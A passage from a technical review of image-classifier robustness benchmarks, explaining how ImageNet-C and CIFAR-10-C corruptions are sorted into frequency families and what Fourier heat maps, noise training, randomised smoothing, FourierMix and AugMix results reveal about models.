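| Uniform brightness shift | 0% | unchanged |
| Lower contrast | 27% | weaker, like everything else |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.4 | about 83% | partly gone |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | about 69% | almost gone |
| One-pixel sideways shift | about 69% | unchanged |
| White noise | 71% | stronger |

Blur, a shift and white noise have nearly the same energy share, although blur removes fine detail, a shift leaves it unchanged and white noise adds to it. The energy share separates brightness and contrast from the other corruptions, but it can't be used to define a middle-frequency group.

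### The published lists

Sun and colleagues divide the 15 corruptions into three groups of five:

- **High:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelate and JPEG.
- **Middle:** defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur and elastic.
- **Low:** brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

They call the groups rough. They put noise, JPEG and pixelate in the high group because clean images have so little energy at high frequencies, and they put contrast and the weather corruptions in the low group because their spectra centre on low frequencies. The middle group contains the remaining corruptions, so its spectrum needn't peak at middle frequencies.

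*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on faster training of a general-purpose vision model, sorts all 19 corruptions, including the four intended for tuning. It follows the Fourier approach of Yin and colleagues and adds a "hybrid" group for corruptions that don't fit the other groups.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, test classifiers on images such as tissue scans and fabrics. They use three frequency categories (low, high and mixed) and pick one corruption to represent each.

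| Corruption | Sun and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Saikia and colleagues | Şirin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | high | high | high | – |
| Speckle noise | – | high | – | – |
| Defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur | middle | middle | high | – |
| Gaussian blur | – | middle | high | high |
| Pixelate, JPEG | high | hybrid | – | – |
| Elastic | middle | hybrid | – | mixed |
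| Snow | low | middle | – | – |
| Fog | low | low | low | low |
| Frost, brightness, contrast | low | low | low | – |
| Saturate, spatter | – | hybrid | – | – |

A dash means the paper doesn't name the corruption in its grouping. Saikia and colleagues rank corruptions on a continuous scale, and the table shows only the types they describe as high or low frequency.

Heinonen, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe the shapes of the spectra in *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing*, without sorting them into three groups. They measured the average change on 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. Noise changed all frequencies equally, the effect of blur weakened as frequency rose, and weather mostly changed low frequencies. Some digital corruptions resembled noise and others resembled blur,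 but pixelate was an outlier.

### Why the lists disagree

#### Blur: middle or high

Saikia and colleagues and Şirin and colleagues sort corruptions by what they change in the image, and a light blur changes mostly fine detail. Sun and colleagues sort by the corrupted image itself. A blurred image has less fine detail than a clean one, unlike a noisy image, so they put blur in the remaining group.

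A corruption's frequency label can also depend on its severity. Saikia and colleagues computed their spectra at severity 1, and Şirin and colleagues used severity 1 for their main results. By the formula above, 78% of the energy that Gaussian blur changes in ImageNet-C lies above 56 cycles (half the top frequency) at severity 1, but only 30% does at severity 5. "High" is therefore a good label for Gaussian blur at severity 1, but "middle" is better at severity 5.

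#### Elastic: middle, hybrid or mixed

The elastic corruption mainly moves pixels, so the two measurements give different results, as they do for the sideways shift. The spectrum of a distorted image looks almost like that of the clean one, but the difference between the two images has energy at both low and high frequencies. Şirin and colleagues find that elastic affects both ends of the spectrum, each less strongly than fog or Gaussian blur does.

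The size of the movement also matters, since a longer shift changes broader patterns. ImageNet-C's elastic transform switches from skewing the image to rippling it at severity 3, so a single frequency label for all five severities will fit some of them badly.

#### Pixelate and JPEG: high or hybrid

Pixelate and JPEG compression both remove real fine detail and add artificial edges. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, pixelate reduces the image to 56 squares across. This removes any original detail above 28 cycles across the image, but the edges of the squares add new high-frequency patterns. JPEG drops fine detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and at low quality it leaves visible steps between the blocks.

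Energy at high frequencies in the spectrum supports the label "high". The label "hybrid" also makes sense, because part of the damage to the picture resembles blur and part resembles noise.

#### Snow: low or middle

The snow corruption mixes in a pale copy of the photograph, which lightens broad areas and is a low-frequency change. It also adds flakes a few pixels wide. If flakes and gaps were each four pixels wide, the pattern would repeat 28 times across a 224-pixel image, a quarter of the way up the frequency scale. Anyone who gives more weight to the flakes will class snow as mid-frequency.

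Image size probably contributes to the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues based their groups on CIFAR-10-C, while Zhang and colleagues tested on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. The two suites use different flakes, streaks and mixing weights.

#### Fog: low, but not only low

All four lists call fog a low-frequency corruption, but it also affects fine detail. Let *k* = *m*/(*m* + *c*₁) be the fraction in the fog formula, with *F* the cloud and *c*₁ its thickness. The difference is then

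$$x'-x=-(1-k)\,x+k\,c_1F$$

The first term lowers the contrast of the photograph, which weakens all its frequencies in the same proportion. At severity 3 of CIFAR-10-C, *k* is 0.57 if the brightest value in the image is 1, so even the finest patterns lose 43% of their strength. The second term is the cloud, which is mostly broad patches.

This loss is hard to see in an ordinary plot because the fine patterns were weak to begin with. When Şirin and colleagues repeated Yin and colleagues' difference measurement with a logarithmic scale, the high-frequency part of fog became visible. So the scale of a plot can change how a corruption looks to someone who sorts by eye, as Sun and colleagues did.

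#### The images themselves

Noise has much the same spectrum on any image, but the spectrum of a contrast or blur corruption depends on the image, because these corruptions scale or remove patterns it already contains. For example, lowering contrast changes more high-frequency energy in close-up photographs of fabric, which have strong fine texture, than in landscapes with large areas of sky. Corruptions sorted by frequency on one set of images may therefore fall into different groups on another.

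### Sorting a new corruption

A tester who wants to add a corruption to the suite, such as the reflection from a dirty windscreen, can classify it with the procedure below, which combines both measurements. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, so anyone who publishes a grouping should state them.

1. **Prepare matching pairs.** Take a random sample of the images from the planned test, a few thousand if possible, at the size at which the corruption will happen. Scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and apply the corruption in memory, because the JPEG storage of the ImageNet-C files adds its own damage to the difference. Check that the clean and corrupted images have exactly the same crop, since even a one-pixel misalignment looks like a high-frequency corruption.

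2. **Compute three spectra.** For each colour channel, transform the clean image, the corrupted image and the difference between them. Square the strengths and average them over the images.

3. **Split the frequencies into bands.** On 32-pixel images, reasonable bands are below 3 cycles, from 3 to 8, and 8 or more. The same proportions on 224-pixel images give boundaries at 21 and 56 cycles. Then work out what share of the difference's energy lies in each band.

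There are no standard boundaries between low, middle and high frequencies. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* sets them at 20% and 80% of the top frequency. It also reverses the usual filter names, using "high-pass" for images that keep the low frequencies and "low-pass" for images that keep the high ones.

4. **Run two controls.** Put white noise and a contrast reduction through the same program. On 32-pixel images, white noise should give about 2%, 16% and 81% in the three bands. With the 1/*f* rule, contrast gives about 44%, 32% and 24%, and on real images its shares should match those of the clean images after removing the average. If either control is far off, the program has a mistake.

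5. **Assign a family.** Call the corruption low if its lowest band has at least as large a share as the contrast control's, high if its top band has more than three-quarters, and middle otherwise. By this rule, Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C is high at severity 1 and middle at severity 5.

6. **Find out what happened to the fine detail.** Divide the corrupted image's energy in the top band by the clean image's. A ratio well above 1 means that the corruption added fine detail, as noise does. A ratio well below 1 means that it removed some, as blur does. If the ratio is close to 1 but the difference has a lot of energy there, the corruption probably moved things around. A ratio that is equally low in every band points to a loss of contrast.

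7. **Repeat at severities 1, 3 and 5.** If the family changes, label each severity separately.

A broad glow in the windscreen reflection would probably be low-frequency, and fine scratches that catch the light would be high-frequency. If the reflection had both, "mixed" would be more accurate, because a single label would leave one out.

When there are no clean originals to subtract, as with photographs from a camera in use, a quicker check is to measure the variance of the Laplacian, a filter that responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) uses this variance to look for damaged images in an unlabelled collection. Blur lowers the variance and most kinds of noise raise it, so an unusually high or low value is suspicious. Wang writes that this check misses changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and so adds a second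 detector. That is right for a uniform brightness shift, but lowering contrast to 40% cuts the variance to 16% of its original value, so the check could easily mistake strong contrast loss for blur.

Computing the averages by family twice, once with snow, elastic, pixelate and JPEG in the groups of Sun and colleagues and once without them, can show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of list. Publishing the energy share of each corruption next to the model's accuracy on it lets readers regroup the results themselves.

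## What results by frequency family show about a model

A classifier's accuracy on low-, mid- and high-frequency corruptions gives a rough idea of which image detail it relies on. A network that depends on fine texture should lose accuracy when noise covers the texture, and one that depends on broad shading should lose accuracy in fog. Averages for each frequency family are imprecise evidence because every real corruption alters many frequencies at once, so researchers also test classifiers on images altered at one frequency at a time.

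### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how often a classifier fails when every test image carries the same faint stripes. Yin and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Pick a frequency (*u*, *v*) and draw the striped wave *U* that contains only this frequency, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed size ε and add it to each colour channel of each test image, with a random sign.
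3. Classify the altered images and record the error rate.
4. Colour the square at (*u*, *v*) on a grid according to that error rate, with zero frequency in the centre.
5. Repeat for every frequency.

The altered image is

$$x'=x+r\,\varepsilon\,U_{u,v}$$

where *r* is +1 or −1. A CIFAR-10 map has 1,024 squares but only 514 different waves, because (*u*, *v*) and (−*u*, −*v*) describe the same stripes. With the 1,000 test images that Yin and colleagues used, one map takes about half a million classifications. For ImageNet they drew only the central 63 by 63 squares but used all 50,000 validation images, which takes nearly 100 million.

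They set ε to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. Spread over a 32×32-pixel channel, a wave of size 4 changes a typical pixel by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than CIFAR-10-C's heaviest Gaussian noise. The ImageNet waves change a typical pixel by 0.07.

The size of the waves strongly affects the result. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's error, averaged over all the waves, was 24% at size 1 and 68% at size 4. At size 40 on ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' map shows at least 95% error over a large area around the centre, so it shows little difference between frequencies there. Maps are comparable only if they use the same size.

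At the standard size, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training both made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest.

#### Noise in a band

Because a single wave is an unusual corruption, Yin and colleagues also tested random noise confined to a band of frequencies, always with the same total size. On noise covering only the nine lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks. The other two did far better on high-frequency noise.

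*The Shape of Events* (2026) uses this test to compare a new edge-based model with a reference model, moving a band of noise up the spectrum on ImageNet images. The new model's advantage is concentrated at high frequencies and narrows in the lower half of the spectrum. A test with ordinary Gaussian noise would not have shown this, because that noise covers all frequencies at once.

#### Turning the map into numbers

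*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks, reduces each CIFAR-10 map to two averages, one for low frequencies, where |*u*| + |*v*| is at most 8, and one for high frequencies, meaning all the rest. Only 145 of the 1,024 squares count as low, so "high" covers 86% of the map, including fairly coarse patterns such as (5, 5). An average over the whole map therefore mostly reflects middle and high frequencies, although most of the energy in photographs is in the small area at the centre.

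### What noise training gains and loses

Yin and colleagues trained the same WideResNet architecture in several ways and tested each network on their version of CIFAR-10-C. For noise training, they added Gaussian noise to every training image, with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. They removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the benchmark tests both.

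The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over the five severities. The families follow Sun and colleagues' grouping, with speckle noise added to the high-frequency family and Gaussian blur to the mid-frequency family.

| Family | Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| High | Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 81 |
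| High | Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| High | Pixelate | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| High | JPEG | 80 | 91 | 85 | 81 |
| Middle | Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 92 |
| Middle | Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Middle | Frosted glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Middle | Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| Middle | Zoom blur | 80 | 82 | 83 | 90 |
| Middle | Elastic | 86 | 84 | 82 | 87 |
| Low | Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
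| Low | Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Low | Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Low | Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 89 |

Noise training raises accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92%, but lowers it on contrast from 82% to 57% and on fog from 90% to 72%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which makes it more accurate on corruptions that damage fine detail but less accurate on those that damage broad patterns.

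They tested the explanation by fitting filters in front of the network, for training as well as testing. One was a low-pass filter. The other was a mild high-pass filter, which removes only the average brightness and the patterns that run exactly horizontally or vertically. These are the family averages (%):

| Training | Clean | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 69.1 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
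| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 89.5 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 79.8 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 77.0 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| High-pass filter | 93.8 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 84.6 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 93.9 |

The filters mostly behave as the explanation predicts. The low-pass filter improves accuracy on the high and middle families and reduces it on the low family, and the high-pass filter reduces accuracy most on the high family. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%, but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%.

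The low-frequency corruptions don't all affect the network in the same way, though. The noise-trained network loses 25 points on contrast and 18 on fog, but it gains 3 on snow, and its loss on brightness (2.5 points) is no more than its loss on clean images. Besides being low-frequency, contrast and fog both make the whole picture fainter. At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, the contrast corruption keeps 15% of the original variation, so a photograph whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 is left with about 0.04, well below the heaviest noise the network learned to ignore. The network may be discarding weak patterns of every frequency, and results by frequency family alone can't distinguish that from a reliance on broad patterns.

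AutoAugment improves the average for all three frequency families and does worse only on pixelate. But Yin and colleagues found frequencies at which it was more fragile than the ordinary network, so a model can improve on every family average and still be less robust at some frequencies.

### The fog-noise experiment

If frequency were the whole story, training on noise with fog's spectrum should protect a network from fog. Yin and colleagues built this "fog noise" by measuring how strongly fog changes each frequency on average, then adding random waves with matching strengths to the training images. Accuracy (%) on the real fog corruption went down at every severity:

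| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog-noise training | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The fog-noise network's heat map improved at low frequencies, meaning the network was more accurate on images with a single broad wave added, but its accuracy on fog fell. A better heat map therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy on a corruption made of the same frequencies.

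Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but not broad patterns. When they trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images, accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones.

Another likely cause is that the fog corruption reduces contrast. Fog noise adds random broad patches but does not fade the photograph. Matching the average spectrum therefore reproduces the amount of change at each frequency but not effects such as fading.

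A result from Saikia and colleagues fits this reading. They took a network trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes and trained it further on images with altered contrast. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, clean error stayed at 11.8%, and average corruption error fell from 40.9% to 39.1%. Training can therefore improve low-frequency robustness, at least when the training images change in the way that fog changes them. Contrast training also improved accuracy on some noise corruptions and reduced it on blur, which a simple split between low and high frequencies wouldn't predict.

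### Certified robustness under corruption

Some classifiers have a mathematical guarantee that no small change to an image can alter the answer. The main way to get this guarantee for large networks is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied to full-size ImageNet images. The procedure makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label.

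A small change to the original image can shift the vote only slightly. If the leading label wins a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the votes and the runner-up a share *p*<sub>B</sub>, the answer can't change within a distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

which is the certified radius. In practice a program estimates a cautious lower limit for *p*<sub>A</sub> from a sample and sets *p*<sub>B</sub> to 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>, which leaves *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>). This is the same expression that Ford and colleagues derived for a linear classifier, with 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub> as the error rate in noise. The difference is that the vote makes it a guarantee for any network. With σ = 0.25, a 90% majority certifies a radius of 0.32 and a 99% majority 0.58.

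The average certified radius is the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues computed it on clean images and on corrupted ones, where the guarantee covers small changes to the corrupted image. They had trained their base networks with Gaussian noise, as smoothing requires.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.25) | ImageNet (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
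| High family | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle family | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low family | 0.301 | 0.155 |

On CIFAR-10, the average radius shrinks by 6% on high-frequency corruptions, 23% on mid-frequency ones and 35% on low-frequency ones. On ImageNet, it shrinks by 74% on low-frequency corruptions. This order fits the trade-off in ordinary noise training. Sun and colleagues concluded that such models aren't ready for use in bad weather.

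Results again differ between corruptions in the same family. In CIFAR-10-C's low-frequency family, the radius is 0.439 for brightness, 0.394 for snow, 0.347 for frost, 0.187 for fog and 0.137 for contrast. Without fog and contrast, the family would average 0.393, better than the middle family.

Part of smoothed networks' accuracy loss on the low family probably comes from smoothing itself, whatever frequencies the networks prefer. At test time, smoothing adds noise of 0.25 to an image that varies by only about 0.04 at the heaviest contrast setting, so the noise is more than six times as strong as the image's own variation. Sun and colleagues argue that the low family isn't simply harder, because networks built for corruption robustness without smoothing stay accurate on it, but that comparison doesn't account for the added noise.

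Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, and that the average is extremely sensitive to gains on easy images. At σ = 0.25, raising the majority class's probability *p*<sub>A</sub> from 99% to 99.99% adds 0.35 to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 50% to 92%. A fall in the average from 0.461 to 0.301 could therefore mean that many images lost their guarantee, or that confident predictions became slightly less confident. Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting how *p*<sub>A</sub> is distributed over the test images.

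#### FourierMix

Sun and colleagues designed FourierMix to reduce the weakness at low frequencies. This data augmentation randomly alters the strength and phase of every frequency in an image and mixes the result with shifted or distorted copies of the image. They combined it with a consistency penalty, which trains the network to give similar predictions for altered copies of the same image.

| Training, all with Gaussian noise | Clean | High | Middle | Low |
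|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| With FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 |
| With a simple consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| With FourierMix and their own penalty | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |

Most of the improvement comes from consistency training, which does not target particular frequencies. FourierMix adds a useful gain on low-frequency corruptions (0.346 to 0.384) and almost none on high-frequency ones.

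### CIFAR-10-F: test sets centred on chosen frequencies

CIFAR-10-C covers the spectrum unevenly, and its corruptions differ in much more than frequency. Sun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-F to fill in the gaps. They add noise to the CIFAR-10 test images whose strength at frequency *f* is

$$\frac{P(f)}{(|f-f_c|+1)^{\alpha}}\times \text{a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2}$$

Here *f*<sub>c</sub> is the centre of the noise and α controls how concentrated the noise is around it. With α = 3, a frequency one cycle from the centre gets an eighth of the centre's weight. With α = 0.5 it gets 71%, so the noise spreads over the whole spectrum. *P*(*f*) follows, within limits, the strength of each frequency in clean images. The reasoning is that an image tolerates more change at frequencies where it has more content. The phases are random.

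Sixteen centres, four values of α and three overall sizes (8, 10 and 12) give 192 test sets. Plotting a model's score against *f*<sub>c</sub> produces a curve instead of three family averages. The curves for two smoothed networks, one trained with AugMix and a consistency penalty and the other with noise and the same penalty, cross in the middle frequencies, so neither network is better at every frequency. FourierMix with its own penalty beat the AugMix network by 11.8% on average.

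CIFAR-10-F can locate the frequency band where a model is weak more precisely than 15 unrelated corruptions can, but it can't replace tests on weather corruptions. Each of its test sets adds random noise and leaves the photograph at full contrast. Fog noise does the same, and training on it made accuracy on fog much worse. So a good score at the lowest centre frequencies is evidence that a model classifies images well despite broad random patches, but fog has to be tested separately.

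### Pushing a network towards one end of the spectrum

Noise training changes many things about a network, so it can't prove that a preference for certain frequencies causes the change in robustness. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, altered the preference directly. During training, they computed how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the network's loss, then took the Fourier transform of the resulting map to see whether the pixels that matter form broad or fine patterns. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded broad patterns or, with the sign reversed, fine ones.

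They tried both directions on networks with a cheap form of adversarial training. These are accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10-C:

| Test images | Pushed to high frequencies | No push | Pushed to low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| Fog | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Motion blur | 67.3 | 65.2 | 72.7 |
| Shot noise | 68.3 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |

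Results on fog and contrast get worse from left to right while results on noise improve, which is the strongest evidence that the preference itself matters. Repeated runs of the first two networks differed by several points, so the gap between neighbouring columns could often be due to chance, but the gap between the outer columns is larger. Part of the drop on fog in the last column comes from lower clean accuracy.

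Pushing an ordinary network without adversarial training towards low frequencies did little harm to its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.3% on Gaussian noise and by 3.6 points on frost, a low-frequency corruption. It fell by 1.7 points on contrast and stayed at 93.1% on clean images. Under strong adversarial attacks, however, accuracy stayed at 0%. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) also separates frequency reliance from adversarial robustness, in networks trained with guidance from brain data.

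#### When a low-frequency preference doesn't help with noise

Other ways of favouring low frequencies have had different results. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, trained a network so that its early layers respond alike to an image and to a blurred copy. Average accuracy on the blur corruptions of CIFAR-10-C rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, but accuracy on noise fell from 51.5% to 49.6%, and the overall gain was only 0.3 points. Nearly all of the loss on noise came from impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 53.4% to 45.9%. Accuracy on the other three noise corruptions changed by 0.3 points or less.

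*Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports a similar result for L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The penalty made the network prefer low frequencies and more robust to reduced resolution, but accuracy fell faster than the baseline's as Gaussian noise increased. Although Gaussian noise belongs to the high-frequency family, it also disturbs broad patterns. A network that has learned to use a few broad patterns, and has never seen noise on them, has no other features to use when noise disturbs them.

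#### FastDINOv2

Zhang and colleagues tried to balance two opposite preferences in FastDINOv2, a cheaper way to train the general-purpose vision model DINOv2. For the first 75% of training, the model sees images shrunk to half their width, which removes fine detail. For the rest, it sees full-size images in which a random square patch carries Gaussian noise. They tested a small version on 100 ImageNet classes with all 19 corruptions. Averaging their accuracies (%) within their own families gives:

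| Family | Ordinary DINOv2 | Small images first | Small images first, then noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.4 | 55.1 | 55.9 |
| Middle | 41.9 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| High (noise only) | 32.8 | 30.9 | 57.3 |
| Hybrid | 58.8 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| All 19 | 46.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |

Starting training with small images shifted the network's robustness slightly towards low-frequency corruptions, with accuracy rising 3.8 points on contrast and falling 2.5 on Gaussian noise. Adding patches of noise to the training images raised accuracy on noise by 26 points without lowering it on low-frequency corruptions. The trade-off in Yin and colleagues' results is therefore avoidable, probably because most of each training image stays clean and the network still learns to use fine detail there.

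The gain disappeared in a larger model trained on all 1,000 classes, where the error on ImageNet-C was 56.7% with FastDINOv2 and 56.5% with ordinary training. FastDINOv2 still shortened training from 16.6 days to 10.3, but its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of starting with small images as a high-frequency bias in their main text and as a low-frequency bias in a table caption. "High-frequency bias" can mean either that a network relies on high frequencies or that it is robust to high-frequency corruptions, and a network that relies on high frequencies is usually weak on those corruptions. The accuracies show which meaning applies.

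### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs of objects. Şirin and colleagues trained networks from scratch on tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces, where the class depends on fine texture. To find out which frequencies the networks used, they deleted one narrow band at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

Most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequency bands, although finer detail predicted the class better. Şirin and colleagues call this a "low-frequency shortcut" and attribute it to shading and camera effects that happen to correlate with certain classes. Removing the lowest bands from both training and test images raised clean accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, removing them raised it by only 0.6%, and the network used a wider range of frequencies.

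The shortcut makes networks fragile in fog. At severity 1, accuracy fell by up to 70% on the texture sets but barely changed on CIFAR-10. Training without the lowest frequency bands recovered up to 40%. Light Gaussian blur did little harm to the original networks because they were not using the fine detail it removed, but in a table of results by frequency family this would look like high-frequency robustness.

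Frequency results also depend on image size. On ground surfaces, the lowest band's contribution to accuracy grew from 28% with 224-pixel images to 41% at 112 pixels and 47% at 56, because shrinking an image concentrates its information in fewer, lower frequencies. A profile measured on small images may therefore exaggerate a network's dependence on broad patterns.

### Reading a three-family profile

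A family score means little without a reference network of the same architecture, trained on the same clean data. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 69% on the high family and 88% on the low one, but the gap alone doesn't show that it "prefers" low frequencies. The heat map shows that it is fragile at nearly all other frequencies, and the two families also differ in how much damage they do.

A change in a model's accuracy on one family can reflect a change in its clean accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' results, adversarial training raises accuracy by 12 points on the high family and 5 on the middle one, and lowers it by 8 on the low one, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 9. Measured from clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network drops 7.4 points on the low family, against 8.2 for the ordinary network. Only fog is clearly worse, with a drop of 14.6 points against 6.3. The noise-trained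 network drops 16.3 points on the low family, so it does lose robustness to low-frequency corruptions.

A large change in a family average may come from only one or two corruptions, so it is worth checking each one. In the studies above, contrast and fog caused most low-frequency failures, and one noise corruption caused the decline on noise that Ranabhat and colleagues reported. If accuracy falls on contrast and fog but holds on snow and brightness, the model probably has trouble with faint images. A test on images with reduced contrast will confirm this more directly than any spectrum.

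Noise and blur also need separate scores, however a paper groups corruptions into families, because a network can be robust to one but not the other. The low-pass filter raised accuracy by an average of 12 points on the six middle-family corruptions but by only 6 points on impulse noise, because noise remains in the frequencies that the filter lets through.

A heat map helps check whether a weakness found on a few corruptions extends across a whole frequency band, but improving the map is a poor goal in itself. Soklaski and colleagues added random waves to the operations that AugMix uses in training. On CIFAR-10, the average error over all waves of size 4 fell from 53% to 19%, while the error on CIFAR-10-C fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. They ask how reliably robustness to single waves predicts robustness to corruptions made up of those waves, and their results suggest a weak link.

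Even a consistent profile doesn't show that frequency is the cause. A network trained on Gaussian noise does well on shot noise, which could be because both are high-frequency corruptions or because they look almost the same. Comparing corruptions that share a frequency range but look different, such as fog and fog noise, can distinguish these explanations.

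## Checking whether training resembled the test

Training a network on Gaussian noise also prepares it for shot noise, so an improvement on shot noise doesn't show that the network can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Readers therefore need to know what a network was trained on to interpret a high score on these suites.

### The rule and the gap in it

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, to declare any they did use, and to tune on the four validation corruptions. They warn that fitting the test corruptions directly would make researchers overestimate a model's robustness. They want a classifier to cope with new corruptions as people cope with a photo filter they have never seen.

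The rule covers only named corruptions, so a network can follow it and still train on something very similar. An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how much this matters. For each corruption and severity in their version of CIFAR-10-C, they trained a network on the other corruptions at that severity and tested it on the one left out. The table gives accuracy (%) for six of the 13 corruptions they could test this way.

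| Corruption left out of training | Ordinary network | Network trained on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 94 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 90 |
| Frosted glass blur | 57 | 85 |
| Contrast | 82 | 90 |
| Fog | 90 | 91 |
| Brightness | 95 | 94 |

None of these networks had trained on its test corruption, but the network tested on Gaussian blur had trained on defocus and zoom blur, and the one tested on impulse noise had trained on shot and speckle noise. Fog and brightness resemble fewer of the other corruptions in the suite and have less room for improvement, and accuracy on them barely changed.

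### How training methods keep to the rule

Yin and colleagues removed only brightness and contrast from AutoAugment before testing it. *AugMix* leaves out more operations that may overlap with the benchmark: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. It also removes them from AutoAugment and marks that version with an asterisk. "AutoAugment" can therefore refer to different training in different papers.

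Methods that train on noise usually follow the rule against training on test corruptions by using a different type of noise. *AugMix* uses uniform noise in its comparison with Patch Gaussian, a method that adds Gaussian noise to a random patch of each training image, because Gaussian noise is in the test. This is a weak safeguard because the patches of uniform noise still lowered the corruption error on ImageNet-C by 12 points on each of the three noise corruptions, compared with an average of about 5 points on the other twelve.

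Researchers can also keep the overlapping operations and disclose them. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) lists every operation in its augmentation and every ImageNet-C corruption, so readers can check its claim that the overlap is small and consists mainly of contrast, brightness and sharpness.

### AugMix step by step

AugMix keeps nine operations. Five are geometric (rotation, and shifting or slanting the image horizontally or vertically). The other four change colours: solarise inverts bright pixels, posterise reduces the number of colour levels, and equalise and autocontrast spread out the range of brightness. The method works as follows:

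1. Copy the image three times and apply a random chain of one to three operations to each copy.
2. Average the three results, using random weights that sum to 1.
3. Mix that average with the original image, again in random proportions.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered version, and train the network to give similar predictions for the original and both versions.

Mixing averages several short chains of operations, which adds variety while keeping the images recognisable and close to the originals. A single long chain can make an image very unrealistic.

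The training objective in step 4 is the usual classification loss plus λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{1}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_{2}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_{3}\|M]\big),\qquad M=\tfrac13(p_1+p_2+p_3)$$

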